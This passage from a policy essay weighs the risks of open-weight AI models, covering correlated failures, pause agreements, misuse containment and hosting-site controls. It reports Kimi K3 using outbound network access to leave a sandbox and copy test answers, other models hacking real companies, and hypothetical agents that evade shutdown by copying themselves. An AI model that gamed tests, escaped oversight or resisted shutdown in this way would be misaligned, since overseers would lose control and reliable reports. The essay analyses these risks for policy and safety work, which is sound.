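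The argument is sound but incomplete, because open models can also create a shared dependence. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products build on the same few models, an unresolved flaw passes into all those products and can make them fail together. Suppose there are 1,000 products, and each underlying model has a 1% chance per year of developing a serious problem. The table compares two ways of building the products.

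| | One model under all 1,000 products | Ten independent models, 100 products each |
|---|---|---|
| Products affected in an average year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same year | 1 in 100 | practically zero |

The average is the same, but a country can cope much better with 100 broken products than with 1,000. This holds for closed models as well. The main factor is how many independent models people use, and open release can raise or lower that number. It lets more companies offer alternatives, but it can also lead everybody to build on the same free download.

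If 1,000 products use a closed model with a flaw, the model's provider can correct them all at once. If the model is open, each product's developer has to install the correction, and if only 70% do, 300 products keep the flaw.

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that wants the United States to produce more open models, writes that Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek have become the world's default choice. It says that independent tests found them much easier to manipulate than American models, and that several write less secure code depending on who the user is. Such a flaw could end up in thousands of programs whose users have never heard of Qwen. The institute is promoting a policy, but its concern also applies to a popular American model.

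Companies can reduce both risks as security teams can, by keeping an existing open model from another developer as a backup.

### A slowdown with copies in circulation

However, Willison reports that on July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They turned to the government, according to Fortune (2026), because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. The laboratories therefore want a neutral way to verify that everyone is slowing down.

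Published weights make an agreement to pause harder to keep. A pause stops work on successors to a dangerous open model, but the model itself stays in use.

Published weights also give a head start to anyone training a model in secret. Inspectors can discover secret training most easily when it needs very many chips. Suppose that training a frontier model from scratch takes 20,000 chips for three months and that inspectors notice any cluster of 10,000 or more. A laboratory that starts from published weights may need only 2,000 chips to improve them. These numbers are hypothetical, but Z.ai made GLM-5.3 in a broadly similar way, by training GLM-5.2 further.

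danielms, who works for a company that serves open models, replies that the main danger lies in the unreleased systems of the leading laboratories, so governments can stop frontier development without banning open weights. This is a strong reply for a short pause in 2026. It gets weaker the longer the pause lasts, because of the falling costs that Toner describes.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the nonproliferation plan that Toner criticised. It would keep chips and weights from terrorists, much as governments do with the materials for nuclear weapons. It also addresses the fear of domination. A state could sabotage the data centres of a rival that was getting close to sole control of superhuman AI, and that threat should deter both sides from trying. Open release undermines the plan because nobody can guard weights that are already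 public or sabotage thousands of private copies. However, the plan leaves the great powers to check each other and gives a small country no protection against either of them.

Chips are easier to control than weights because people can't copy them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if governments apply them at the right points. Although Buterin distrusts central control, he suggested in January 2025 that chip makers build in a way to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency. That would slow copies with their safeguards removed on large rented clusters, along with everything else running there, but it wouldn't affect a small model on a laptop.

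A slowdown can also concentrate power. WKAR quotes Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who says that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most computing power and money. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. Frosst and the other companies WKAR quotes compete with the leaders and would lose from a freeze, but their reasoning is hard to fault, because whoever is ahead when an industry-wide freeze begins stays ahead. People who most fear domination may want both open models and a slowdown, and find that each makes the other harder to achieve.

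Publishing an American frontier model would give Chinese companies more to learn from, because they could study and retrain the model itself. They already learn from the outputs of American models, from published techniques and from methods that others have proven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the American laboratories. If those laboratories held their models back for longer, the article argues, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and the true gap might not shrink.

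### Tools for repressive governments

Open weights can disperse power among countries and still concentrate it within one. In an example with invented figures, a government wants to read the private messages of ten million citizens, who each send 40 a day. If an officer can read 2,000 messages a day, the government needs 200,000 officers. A model that reads 10,000 messages for a dollar could do the same work for 40,000 dollars a day. A shortage of loyal staff has long limited repression, and a downloaded model removes much of that limit.

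A closed provider could notice such a customer and close the account. An open model's licence is a poor substitute. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese organisations used Meta's open models for military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this.

Although Amodei criticizes open release, he replied in his July statement for Anthropic that his greatest fear is an authoritarian government building models more powerful than America's. He considers it irrelevant whether anyone publishes those models, since the most dangerous model might go only to an army and a secret police. He wants to prevent this outcome by keeping advanced chips out of China, a policy that would also protect his company's lead.

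He is probably right about China, which can train its own models. Open weights matter more to repressive governments that can't, and there are many more of those. They also matter to those governments' opponents, who can use an open model to translate banned books or look for spyware on their phones. But equal access to the weights does not give the two sides equal power, because a government has more money for computing and can force telephone companies to hand over messages.

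### Kimi K3 and the claim about loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their framework because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add the risk if such evidence emerges.

An incident from August 2026 looks at first like such evidence. The American company Frontier Security was testing how well Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could defend computer systems in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, the sandbox blocked incoming connections but let the model send requests out. Kimi K3 used this gap to find the test's solutions on GitHub and copy them.

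Reports differ on whose sandbox it was. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes it as the British government's, while Business Standard says it was Frontier Security's own and used test software from the UK's AISI. Frontier Security blames the incident on the model's lack of internal restraint, while AISI blames the tester's configuration, as Callahan reports for the news site Forkast. Both explanations can be true, because the configuration mistake made the shortcut possible and the model took it.

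Kimi K3 behaved rather mildly compared with closed models. It attacked nobody, whereas models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently left their test environments and hacked real companies, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Those models were unreleased, or their testers had deliberately lowered the safeguards. OpenAI stresses these conditions when discussing separate incidents in which its models reached the internet during outside tests. That is a fair point about ordinary customers, but it is little reassurance about open models, because anyone can run them with lowered safeguards all the time.

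The incidents therefore support Tse and colleagues on one question. They give no reason to think that open models are more prone to misbehave than closed ones. To compare them properly, researchers would have to run open models, copies with their safeguards removed, and closed models many times in the same leaky sandbox and count how often each takes the shortcut.

But the harm also depends on whether anyone can stop a model that misbehaves. Suppose 100 agents built on closed models and 100 built on open models escape their operators' control each year. If the providers of closed models can shut down 95 of theirs, and the scattered users of open models can shut down only 60, then 5 closed agents keep running, compared with 40 open ones. Open release would leave eight times as many agents out of control, even though the open models are no less obedient. These shutdown rates are guesses, and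 nobody has measured the real ones.

An agent that runs on open weights could also survive more easily, because it could download another copy of itself, while a closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could run anywhere else. The open model would still need hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, or about ten chips with 140 gigabytes each. Somebody has to pay for those chips, and their owner can switch them off. Hardware becomes less of an obstacle as smaller models become more capable.

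Parts of the framework are hard to reconcile with its decision to exclude this risk. Tse and colleagues list misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, among the sources of threat, and they write that open release widens every category on that list. They also warn that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it. These are reasons to expect some added risk, even if no incident has yet shown it. "No substantial evidence" is a fair summary of the public record on how models behave, but it is too weak a reason to leave a risk out of a framework for releases that nobody can undo. The exclusion also suits Z.ai, which co-authored the framework and publishes open models.

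Developers can at least test for the problem. Before Thinking Machines published its Inkling models, it asked Apollo Research, a safety organisation, to look for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. The testers found no meaningful risk beyond that of existing open models. This is again the marginal standard, which doesn't establish how much risk the existing models pose.

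### Tiers, delays and schedules

Between a fully closed model and a public download there are several intermediate arrangements. The table shows what each of them preserves.

| Arrangement | Outsiders can examine the weights | Users keep the model if the supplier stops | The developer can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service | no | no | yes |
| Hosted retraining | no, but they can adapt the model | no | yes |
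| Vetted research on the developer's machines | yes, those it admits | no | yes |
| Download for approved users | yes, those it approves | yes | only if every holder cooperates |
| Public weights after a delay | yes | yes | no |

Thinking Machines would move a model through stages like these and widen access only when the evidence supports it. The stages need not end in publication. The company sells hosted retraining, so it has a financial interest in that stage, but it admits it has not settled what evidence should justify each step or how to measure whether society is ready.

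*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers in which only credentialed researchers can use the strongest models, as with some collections of medical data. Letting approved users download the weights seems to offer nearly every benefit, provided nobody leaks them. If each approved organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of losing the weights through theft or carelessness, 20 organisations have about a 10% chance of at least one leak in a given year, and 500 have about a 92% chance. Verified downloads can therefore serve a small research community, but they can't spread power widely without the weights soon reaching unapproved users.

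A voluntary tier also binds only the developers who accept it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues therefore want shared standards. Amodei accepts that the mandatory tests he wants would work only if China took part. He thinks China might, at least to prevent biological weapons.

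The Manhattan Institute suggests giving leading American laboratories the exemption from competition law they want, so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would answer some of Frosst's complaint, because the companies that gain from cooperation would also have to share something with their competitors. The institute admits that the range between models good enough to compete with Chinese ones and models too dangerous to publish may be narrow. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators whenever a model was due and the results were doubtful.

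Longer delays also make a published model less useful as a check on the power of whoever has the newest one. A year's delay might matter little to a small business, since last year's model will still answer its customers, but it could matter a great deal to a country that fears its neighbour.

*Beyond the Binary* accepts that some models may become too dangerous for any open tier, which could leave most of the world without them. These would probably be the models that confer the most power, so if nobody may download them, people need other protection against their owners. This could include inspectors with a legal right to see how a company uses its best model internally, rules that require the company to serve its critics and competitors on equal terms, or joint control by several states. Each of these depends on courts and governments that can stand up to the owner, so countries would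 need to set up these protections before any owner becomes powerful enough to refuse them.

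## Which kinds of misuse are hardest to contain

Inspections and staged access work only while somebody controls the model. After publication, the outcome depends on how well society can contain each kind of misuse. The same stripped model can help with a scam, a bombing and a biological attack, and the means of stopping the three have little in common. Six tests make them easier to compare:

- *Number of people.* How many people could cause the harm with a model's help?
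- *Physical input.* Do they need something that leaves a trace, such as a chemical or a DNA order?
- *Detection.* Can anyone notice in time to prevent the harm or limit it?
- *Speed of defence.* How quickly can a protective measure reach the people at risk?
- *Damage from one success.* How bad is a single case?
- *Reversibility.* Can anyone repair the damage afterwards?

Counterfeit money is relatively easy to contain by most of these criteria. Many people own a printer, but convincing paper is hard to get, shops can check each note, and a single forged note costs its victim little. Countries can therefore tolerate some counterfeiting. The three harms below are harder to contain, each for different reasons.

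### Sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation legally permitted to view and assess images of child sexual abuse so that it can get them removed. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year.

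Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that 6,310 AI-generated still images were assessed in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 growth in the combined total of stills and videos at 14%, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills. The number of stills must then have fallen by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose sharply. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year will end with about 80% more stills than 2024, a steep rise but less sudden than the half-year figure suggests.

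These counts include only what analysts found, so they depend on where the analysts looked, and one large forum can add thousands of items. AI-generated material is still a small share of all the abuse material the IWF deals with.

The totals cover every kind of AI tool, including closed services, and the IWF complains that some companies launched image generators without adequate safeguards. Open image models matter because users can adapt one to a particular person and run it offline, as Kapoor and colleagues found for sexual images of adults. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 of these custom models on a single dark-web forum, some made to depict children whose abuse the police already knew about. The files that customise a model are small and easy to pass on.

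Some of the best evidence on fake nudes of adults concerns tools that anyone can use in a browser. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the research group AI Forensics describes a near absence of safeguards in Hugging Face's "Spaces", free demonstrations that run a model without any installation. Seven of the nine image-editing tools it tested produced fake nudes without any attempt to get around a safeguard, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The summary of Moon's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026) extends this result to "the majority of its models", which is far too broad for a site with more than three million models. But the test does show that a person needs neither skill nor a computer of their own to make these images. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools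 targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found hosted tools made specifically to undress named American politicians, including sitting members of Congress.

Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) states that the figures include images manipulated without AI.

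This harm is hard to contain by nearly every test. Millions of people could cause it, often using only photographs from a social media account. Victims usually learn of an image only after someone has shared it, and may never learn of one that stays on its maker's computer. Websites can block copies of images already identified, but a model can produce new ones. The damage to the person in an image can be severe, and nobody can recall the copies. This harm gets less attention in debates about frontier models, perhaps because one image does no damage to a power grid or an economy.

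### Fraud and impersonation

Criminals use AI to write convincing scam messages and to imitate the voices and faces of people their victims trust. Bengio and colleagues consider these scams well documented but find that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Two kinds of large figures circulate despite this.

The FBI's complaint centre counted 16.6 billion dollars of reported losses from internet crime of all kinds in the United States in 2024. The true total is higher because many victims never complain, but most of these crimes also work without AI. Forecasts of future losses can help a bank plan, but they are not evidence that AI has already caused such losses. The consultancy Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses to 40 billion dollars by 2027, from about 12 billion in 2023. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting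 Major Risks from AI* collects predictions about cybercrime losses made by experts, practised forecasters and the public.

Even if we could measure total losses from misuse perfectly, we would know little about how much open-weight models added to them. Suppose, using invented shares, that a country loses 10 billion dollars to fraud in a year and AI played some part in a fifth of it, or 2 billion. If half of those frauds would have succeeded with an ordinary email or phone call, AI added 1 billion. If the criminals could have got the same help from a closed service in 70% of the remaining cases, open models account for 300 million, or 3% of the total. People who blame open models for the whole 10 billion are assuming that AI played a part in every fraud and that none would have succeeded without it or with a closed service, while those who dismiss the problem are assuming that AI rarely plays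 a part or that nearly all of these frauds would have succeeded without an open model.

Open models seem to help supply criminal tools. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored language models, cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly use such models to run malicious services that they offer to others. Fraudsters who buy access to these services don't have to download a model, so the number of potential users is very large. However, each service also gives the police a single operator to look for.

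Fraud also has a weak point that image abuse lacks, because the criminal has to receive the money. A bank can hold unusual transfers and call the customer, whether or not AI wrote the message or imitated the voice, and it can introduce this rule for all customers at once. A finance department can require staff to confirm payment instructions by calling a number they already have. Banks can also refund victims, although someone still bears the loss.

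These defences limit fraud but don't stop it. How far they limit it depends on how much inconvenience customers will accept, since every delay that catches a fraudster also delays honest people. Societies therefore manage fraud from year to year, and a release could make it considerably worse without making it unmanageable.

### Planning an attack

Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tests how AI models answer people who are planning violence. For the second edition of its benchmark, in October 2026, it put 627 requests to each model. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with graver subjects counting for more.

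Of the 134 models tested, 81 gave a complete answer, 51 gave some useful advice, and two passed, both from Anthropic according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Two press reports that sound contradictory can therefore both be right. CBS News writes that three in five models failed, while The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all but two gave useful information.

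With their safeguards in place, open models scored about as well as closed ones. For both kinds, the reason a user gave strongly affected the response. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for those who said they were safety researchers. An attacker who is willing to lie therefore has some chance with a closed model too, but the provider can see the conversation.

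All 13 models that had been stripped of their refusals failed the test. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta published in 2024, scored 97 in its original form and about 3 without its refusals. It is small enough, at eight billion parameters, to run on a laptop.

That fall of 94 points measures willingness to answer. Removing refusals adds no knowledge, and a small model from 2024 has less knowledge of chemistry and makes more mistakes than a current one. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its benchmark records only whether a model provides what the user requested, not whether anyone could use the answer, so a confident but useless answer can count as a failure. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices received plenty of help and still got stuck, partly because some of it was wrong.

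In a smaller pilot in July, the group came closer to measuring uplift by checking whether each answer went beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. About a third of nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models contained usable help, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of the dangerous requests. The pilot allowed no follow-up questions, so a persistent user might have got more help.

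There are almost no documented cases of terrorists using stripped models. The October report found one, in which a self-described Nazi took a model without safeguards, gave it a persona and sold access to it as a chatbot. According to CBS News, the organisation behind the report found no other evidence of use by terrorists or extremist groups. This presumably refers to stripped models, because the organisation also lists more than 30 plots and attacks, with over 70 deaths in total, in which some AI tool was used to help. In one, a car bomb killed at least a dozen people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. The plotters' engineer had used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. ChatGPT is a closed service, and nobody has shown that the attack would have failed without it.

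The near absence of known cases is some evidence that attackers have little need for these models, but it is weaker than it looks because misuse of a private copy is as hard to detect here as it is in hacking.

Sceptics have better arguments than the lack of cases. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) point out that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, CSIS, an American think tank, expects extremists to use AI opportunistically, with an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". But a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a laptop is now cheap, fairly reliable and easy to adapt, so the sceptics' own criteria imply that terrorists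 will adopt it. The sceptics could still be right that it will change little, because attacks such as driving a car into a crowd require no technical expertise.

According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire terrorism experts. Conventional attacks are much more likely, so this advice is reasonable for closed models, where a provider that recognises a plot can report it. For an open model, the same effort produces refusals that last a few days before someone removes them.

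How well a society can contain attack planning depends mostly on the weapon. Governments can require shops to report sales of explosive ingredients, and guns often require a licence, but getting a vehicle or a knife leaves no useful trace. Police discover many plots because the plotters talk to somebody. A lonely person who confides in a private chatbot may talk to nobody else, and this seems to me a more plausible danger than better bomb instructions. Guards and barriers protect only particular places. A single successful attack can kill dozens of people, which is terrible but well short of a catastrophe for a whole society.

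### Why the number of capable people matters

Suppose each person who is able to carry out a certain attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of trying and succeeding. If *N* people are able to do it and act independently, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*N*

| People able to do it | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
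| 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | practically certain |

*Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) argues that lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motive. If so, removing one obstacle can raise the risk a great deal. Suppose a million people can run a suitable model, one in ten of them has a place to work and the money for equipment, and one in ten of those has the necessary training, which leaves 10,000 people. A model good enough to replace the training raises the number to 100,000. The yearly chance of an attack then goes from 10% to 63% solely because more people have the means, without anyone becoming more violent.

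"Able" is a matter of degree, however. Zhang's attributes for describing attackers include technical skill, organisation and infrastructure, and a model supplies only some of these. The people it newly enables will on average be less capable than those who were already able, so their chance of success should be lower. If 1,000 experts keep the original chance and 99,000 newcomers have a tenth of it, the yearly risk is about 10%, which is much lower than 63% but still ten times the risk from the experts alone.

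Measures that make each attempt less likely to succeed lower the risk, but they must be very effective when many people are capable of an attack and one success is a disaster. With 100,000 capable people, cutting each person's chance of success to a tenth lowers the yearly risk of disaster from 63% to 10%, while halving that chance lowers the risk only to 39%. For fraud, by contrast, halving each criminal's success rate roughly halves the losses, which a government could fairly call a major success.

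The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a general argument from this kind of reasoning in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn balls that are beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main illustration is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with simple materials. Physicists could not have known in advance that nuclear weapons would need rare and closely guarded materials.

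His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Three features define that condition:

1. States can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
2. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race.
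3. People's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Open release matters to this argument because it gives more people a capability and makes prevention harder, since no provider is monitoring use. The remedies Bostrom examines include far more effective policing, with surveillance of everybody if necessary, and effective global governance. He regarded the hypothesis as an open question, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

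One objection to Bostrom's idea of a "black ball", a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it, is that none has appeared. By devastation he means something like the death of 15% of the world's population, or more than 1.2 billion people today. Of the harms considered here, only a severe engineered pandemic could plausibly come near that, and the evidence that a model could enable a novice to cause one is weak. The objection is sound, but an event with far fewer deaths would still fail the no-catastrophe standard. For example, a pandemic that killed one person in a thousand would kill eight million people.

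Total surveillance may be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent, because a state that can watch everyone all the time can also crush any opposition. Bostrom acknowledges this risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to intrusive controls on AI applies here too. People who accept Bostrom's reasoning about numbers can reject total surveillance and still draw the modest conclusion that the few capabilities that would let one person kill very many others should be released slowly.

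Another reply is that Bostrom's urn of inventions also contains protective ones. Clean indoor air or a vaccine developed in weeks would reduce every attacker's chance of success at once, without anyone having to watch 100,000 people. This is the most attractive way out of the dilemma, but it depends on the order in which the inventions arrive and on someone paying to deploy them.

### Hosting sites

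Once a model is public, the most direct remaining control is over the sites that distribute copies. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, November 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reported that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were labeled as having had their safeguards removed. In late September, Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised uncensored models. The two counts used different criteria, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

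Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other models from the same creator stayed up, as did similarly advertised models from other people. The makers of one of these claimed to have tested it on producing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

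The line is hard to draw for a stripped model with no stated purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that "abliterated", the usual term for these models, doesn't mean harmful, and that refusals also block useful work. His example was his company's investigation of the July break-in. By the company's account, it used GLM-5.2 for that work, but nothing in the account indicates that anyone had to remove the model's safeguards first, so the example supports the case for open models more than the case for stripped copies.

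Tech Against Terrorism (2026) wants strict limits on stripped models but no ban on open ones, and says that the proportionate place to act is "at the distribution and evaluation layers". According to CBS News, the group proposes barring stripped models from public repositories. The National quotes a milder version, in which hosting sites would keep stripped models that fail an independent test out of search results and recommendations, and verify the identity of anyone who downloads one. Jernite calls some of the group's recommendations incompatible with open research. Identity checks would burden students and hobbyists, but less than removal would, and a researcher who studies how safeguards fail could pass them.

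A model removed from one platform can still be shared on another. In 2025, the model-sharing platform Civitai banned models of real people, and users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that they were still there more than a week after that report. When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, some bloggers urged people to save private copies of the models they cared about, Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* reports. Removing models from the platform later would not delete those copies.

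Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thinks removal is still useful. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that this is different from offering a stripped model to everyone. How much removal helps depends on who causes the harm. Imagine that 100,000 people would make a fake nude of a colleague if a website did it in one click, but only 5,000 of them would bother to find, download and set up a model. Closing the website would prevent 95% of the harm. Now imagine that four out of five people planning a massacre would keep looking until they found a copy. Removal would prevent a fifth of the attempts, which in the example with 100,000 capable people lowers the yearly risk from 63% to 55%.

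Hosting sites therefore have the most influence over image abuse. They have the least excuse for inaction when the tool runs on their own servers, as with Spaces, because they then have the same control over it as a closed provider.

### Clouds, courts, police and payments

Governments could require cloud companies to verify who rents large amounts of computing power and to act on reports of abuse. This would reach criminals who want to run the largest models, such as Kimi K3, and could expose the hijacked accounts that some attackers already use to run open models. It would do nothing about image generators or small language models. According to LBC, one stripped model in the October test could run on a phone. Requiring cloud companies to inspect what customers do with the machines would catch more misuse, but it would also destroy the privacy that leads hospitals and security teams to run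 their own models. Checking identities and responding to complaints seems the better policy.

Liability works against defendants who can be found and have something to lose, such as Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy for 12.93 billion dollars, but not against an anonymous person who uploads a model stripped of its safeguards. In the United States, the proposed STOP CSAM Act would extend the liability of companies that host or promote child abuse material, with fines of up to 1 million dollars per incident, or 5 million if a child comes to harm, according to the Internet Watch Foundation. Courts could also hold the original developer responsible for misuse it should have foreseen. This would make developers more careful before release, when care matters most, but it might also lead them to publish less, and it would be difficult to enforce against a developer abroad. Liability also couldn't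 compensate the victims of a catastrophe such as a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

Even when a model can't be recalled, police can still act against the people who misuse it. Britain has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to create child abuse images or to supply such a model, and developing one carries up to five years in prison. This law is workable because a model built for this purpose has no innocent use. Extending it to every model with its safeguards removed would criminalise everyone who makes or supplies one, including security researchers. The law also differs between countries. No federal law in the United States explicitly prohibits these generators, and one district court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images. The EU was still negotiating its rules when the IWF published its report in March.

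Payment companies have acted faster than legislators at least once, when pressure from payment processors led Civitai to ban models of real people. Payment controls work on anyone who wants to make money, including the seller of the neo-Nazi chatbot. They don't work on people who share files for free, as with the 5,000 models that reappeared on Hugging Face. Letting payment companies decide what may be published also has a drawback, because they aren't accountable to voters and tend to drop whatever might embarrass them.

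None of these measures is much use against someone who already has a copy of the model, doesn't want money and intends to act only once. A person planning a biological attack is more likely to fit that description than a fraudster or a blackmailer. Preventing such an attack therefore has to depend mostly on physical barriers, such as screening DNA orders.

### Predictions about the first major attack

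Debates about catastrophic misuse have few cases to draw on, and either side can explain away almost anything afterwards. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) try to address this in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. They imagine that a major terrorist attack with AI has already happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments contributed to it. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur, along with two hypothetical scenarios.

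Such predictions are useful because they commit people to a position before the facts are known. A forecast that "AI will make terrorism worse" is too vague to be proved wrong. The six tests suggest more specific predictions, which are not in the Belfer paper. If private models are as attractive to attackers as their critics fear, police should find copies with their safeguards removed on seized computers within a couple of years, in cases where a closed service had refused or blocked the suspect. If physical inputs are the main barrier, more plots should fail while people are buying materials than while they are doing research. If the sceptics are right that terrorists prefer simple methods, attackers who use AI should continue to rely on cars, guns and familiar explosives.

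A single event would be weak evidence of how dangerous open models are. An attack with a closed model, for example, would count against the view that only open models are dangerous, but it wouldn't show that open ones are safe. A public record of plots, including failed ones, would be more informative. It would list which model the plotters used, what they got from it and what they lacked.

### Five harms on six tests

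The table applies the tests to the three harms above and to cyberattack and biological attack. "Easier" means that the answer makes the harm easier to contain, and "harder" means the opposite. The ratings are judgements about late 2026.

| Test | Sexual images | Fraud | Attack planning | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Harder: a browser or laptop is enough | Harder: criminals sell the tools as a service | Harder: simple attacks take little skill | Mixed: skill still helps, but models replace more of it | Mixed: laboratory work still seems to stop most novices |
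| Physical input | Harder: photographs are enough | Mixed: no materials, but the money must reach an account | Mixed: explosives leave traces, a car doesn't | Harder: attackers can rent or hijack computers | Mixed: suppliers can screen DNA orders, but some don't |
| Detection | Harder: victims usually find out after sharing | Mixed: banks can spot unusual transfers | Mixed: purchases and tip-offs reveal some plots | Mixed: alarms help if someone responds | Harder: a disease may spread before doctors recognise it |
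| Speed of defence | Mixed: sites can block known images, but new ones replace them | Easier: a bank can change its rules for all customers | Mixed: guards and barriers protect only some places | Mixed: many machines get a fix in weeks, some never | Harder: vaccines and cleaner air take months or years |
| Damage from one success | Mixed: grave for the victim, limited for society | Easier: usually one person's or firm's money | Mixed: dozens may die | Mixed: usually one organisation, sometimes thousands | Harder: millions could die |
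| Reversibility | Harder: copies keep circulating | Mixed: banks can refund some losses | Harder: nobody can undo deaths or injuries | Mixed: backups restore systems, but not secrets | Harder: deaths are final and the disease may persist |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because sexual images and biological attack each have four "harder" entries but are opposite problems. Image abuse happens every day, and no available measure will end it, so the aim is to reduce the number of victims, and a measure that spares a third of them is worth having. Fraud is a similar problem, though banks make it easier to contain. Evidence on both accumulates as the harm does, so governments can try a measure, count the cases and adjust it.

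As far as anyone knows, no one has carried out a biological attack with a model's help, and it may never happen, whereas fake images have already harmed thousands of people. But governments can't learn from a series of small failures if the first biological attack kills a million people. They have to act on indirect evidence, such as laboratory trials and tests of DNA suppliers, before the capability is public.

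Cyberattacks can be common harms or rare catastrophes. Ransomware attacks on small businesses such as dental practices are common, and insurers can count the cases. An attack that shut down most of a country's hospitals through software they share would be rare and catastrophic, even if it used the same model and the same kind of flaw. Attack planning lies in between. The attacks happen often enough that they aren't hypothetical, but they are too limited to threaten a society unless the planner uses one of the weapons in the last two columns.
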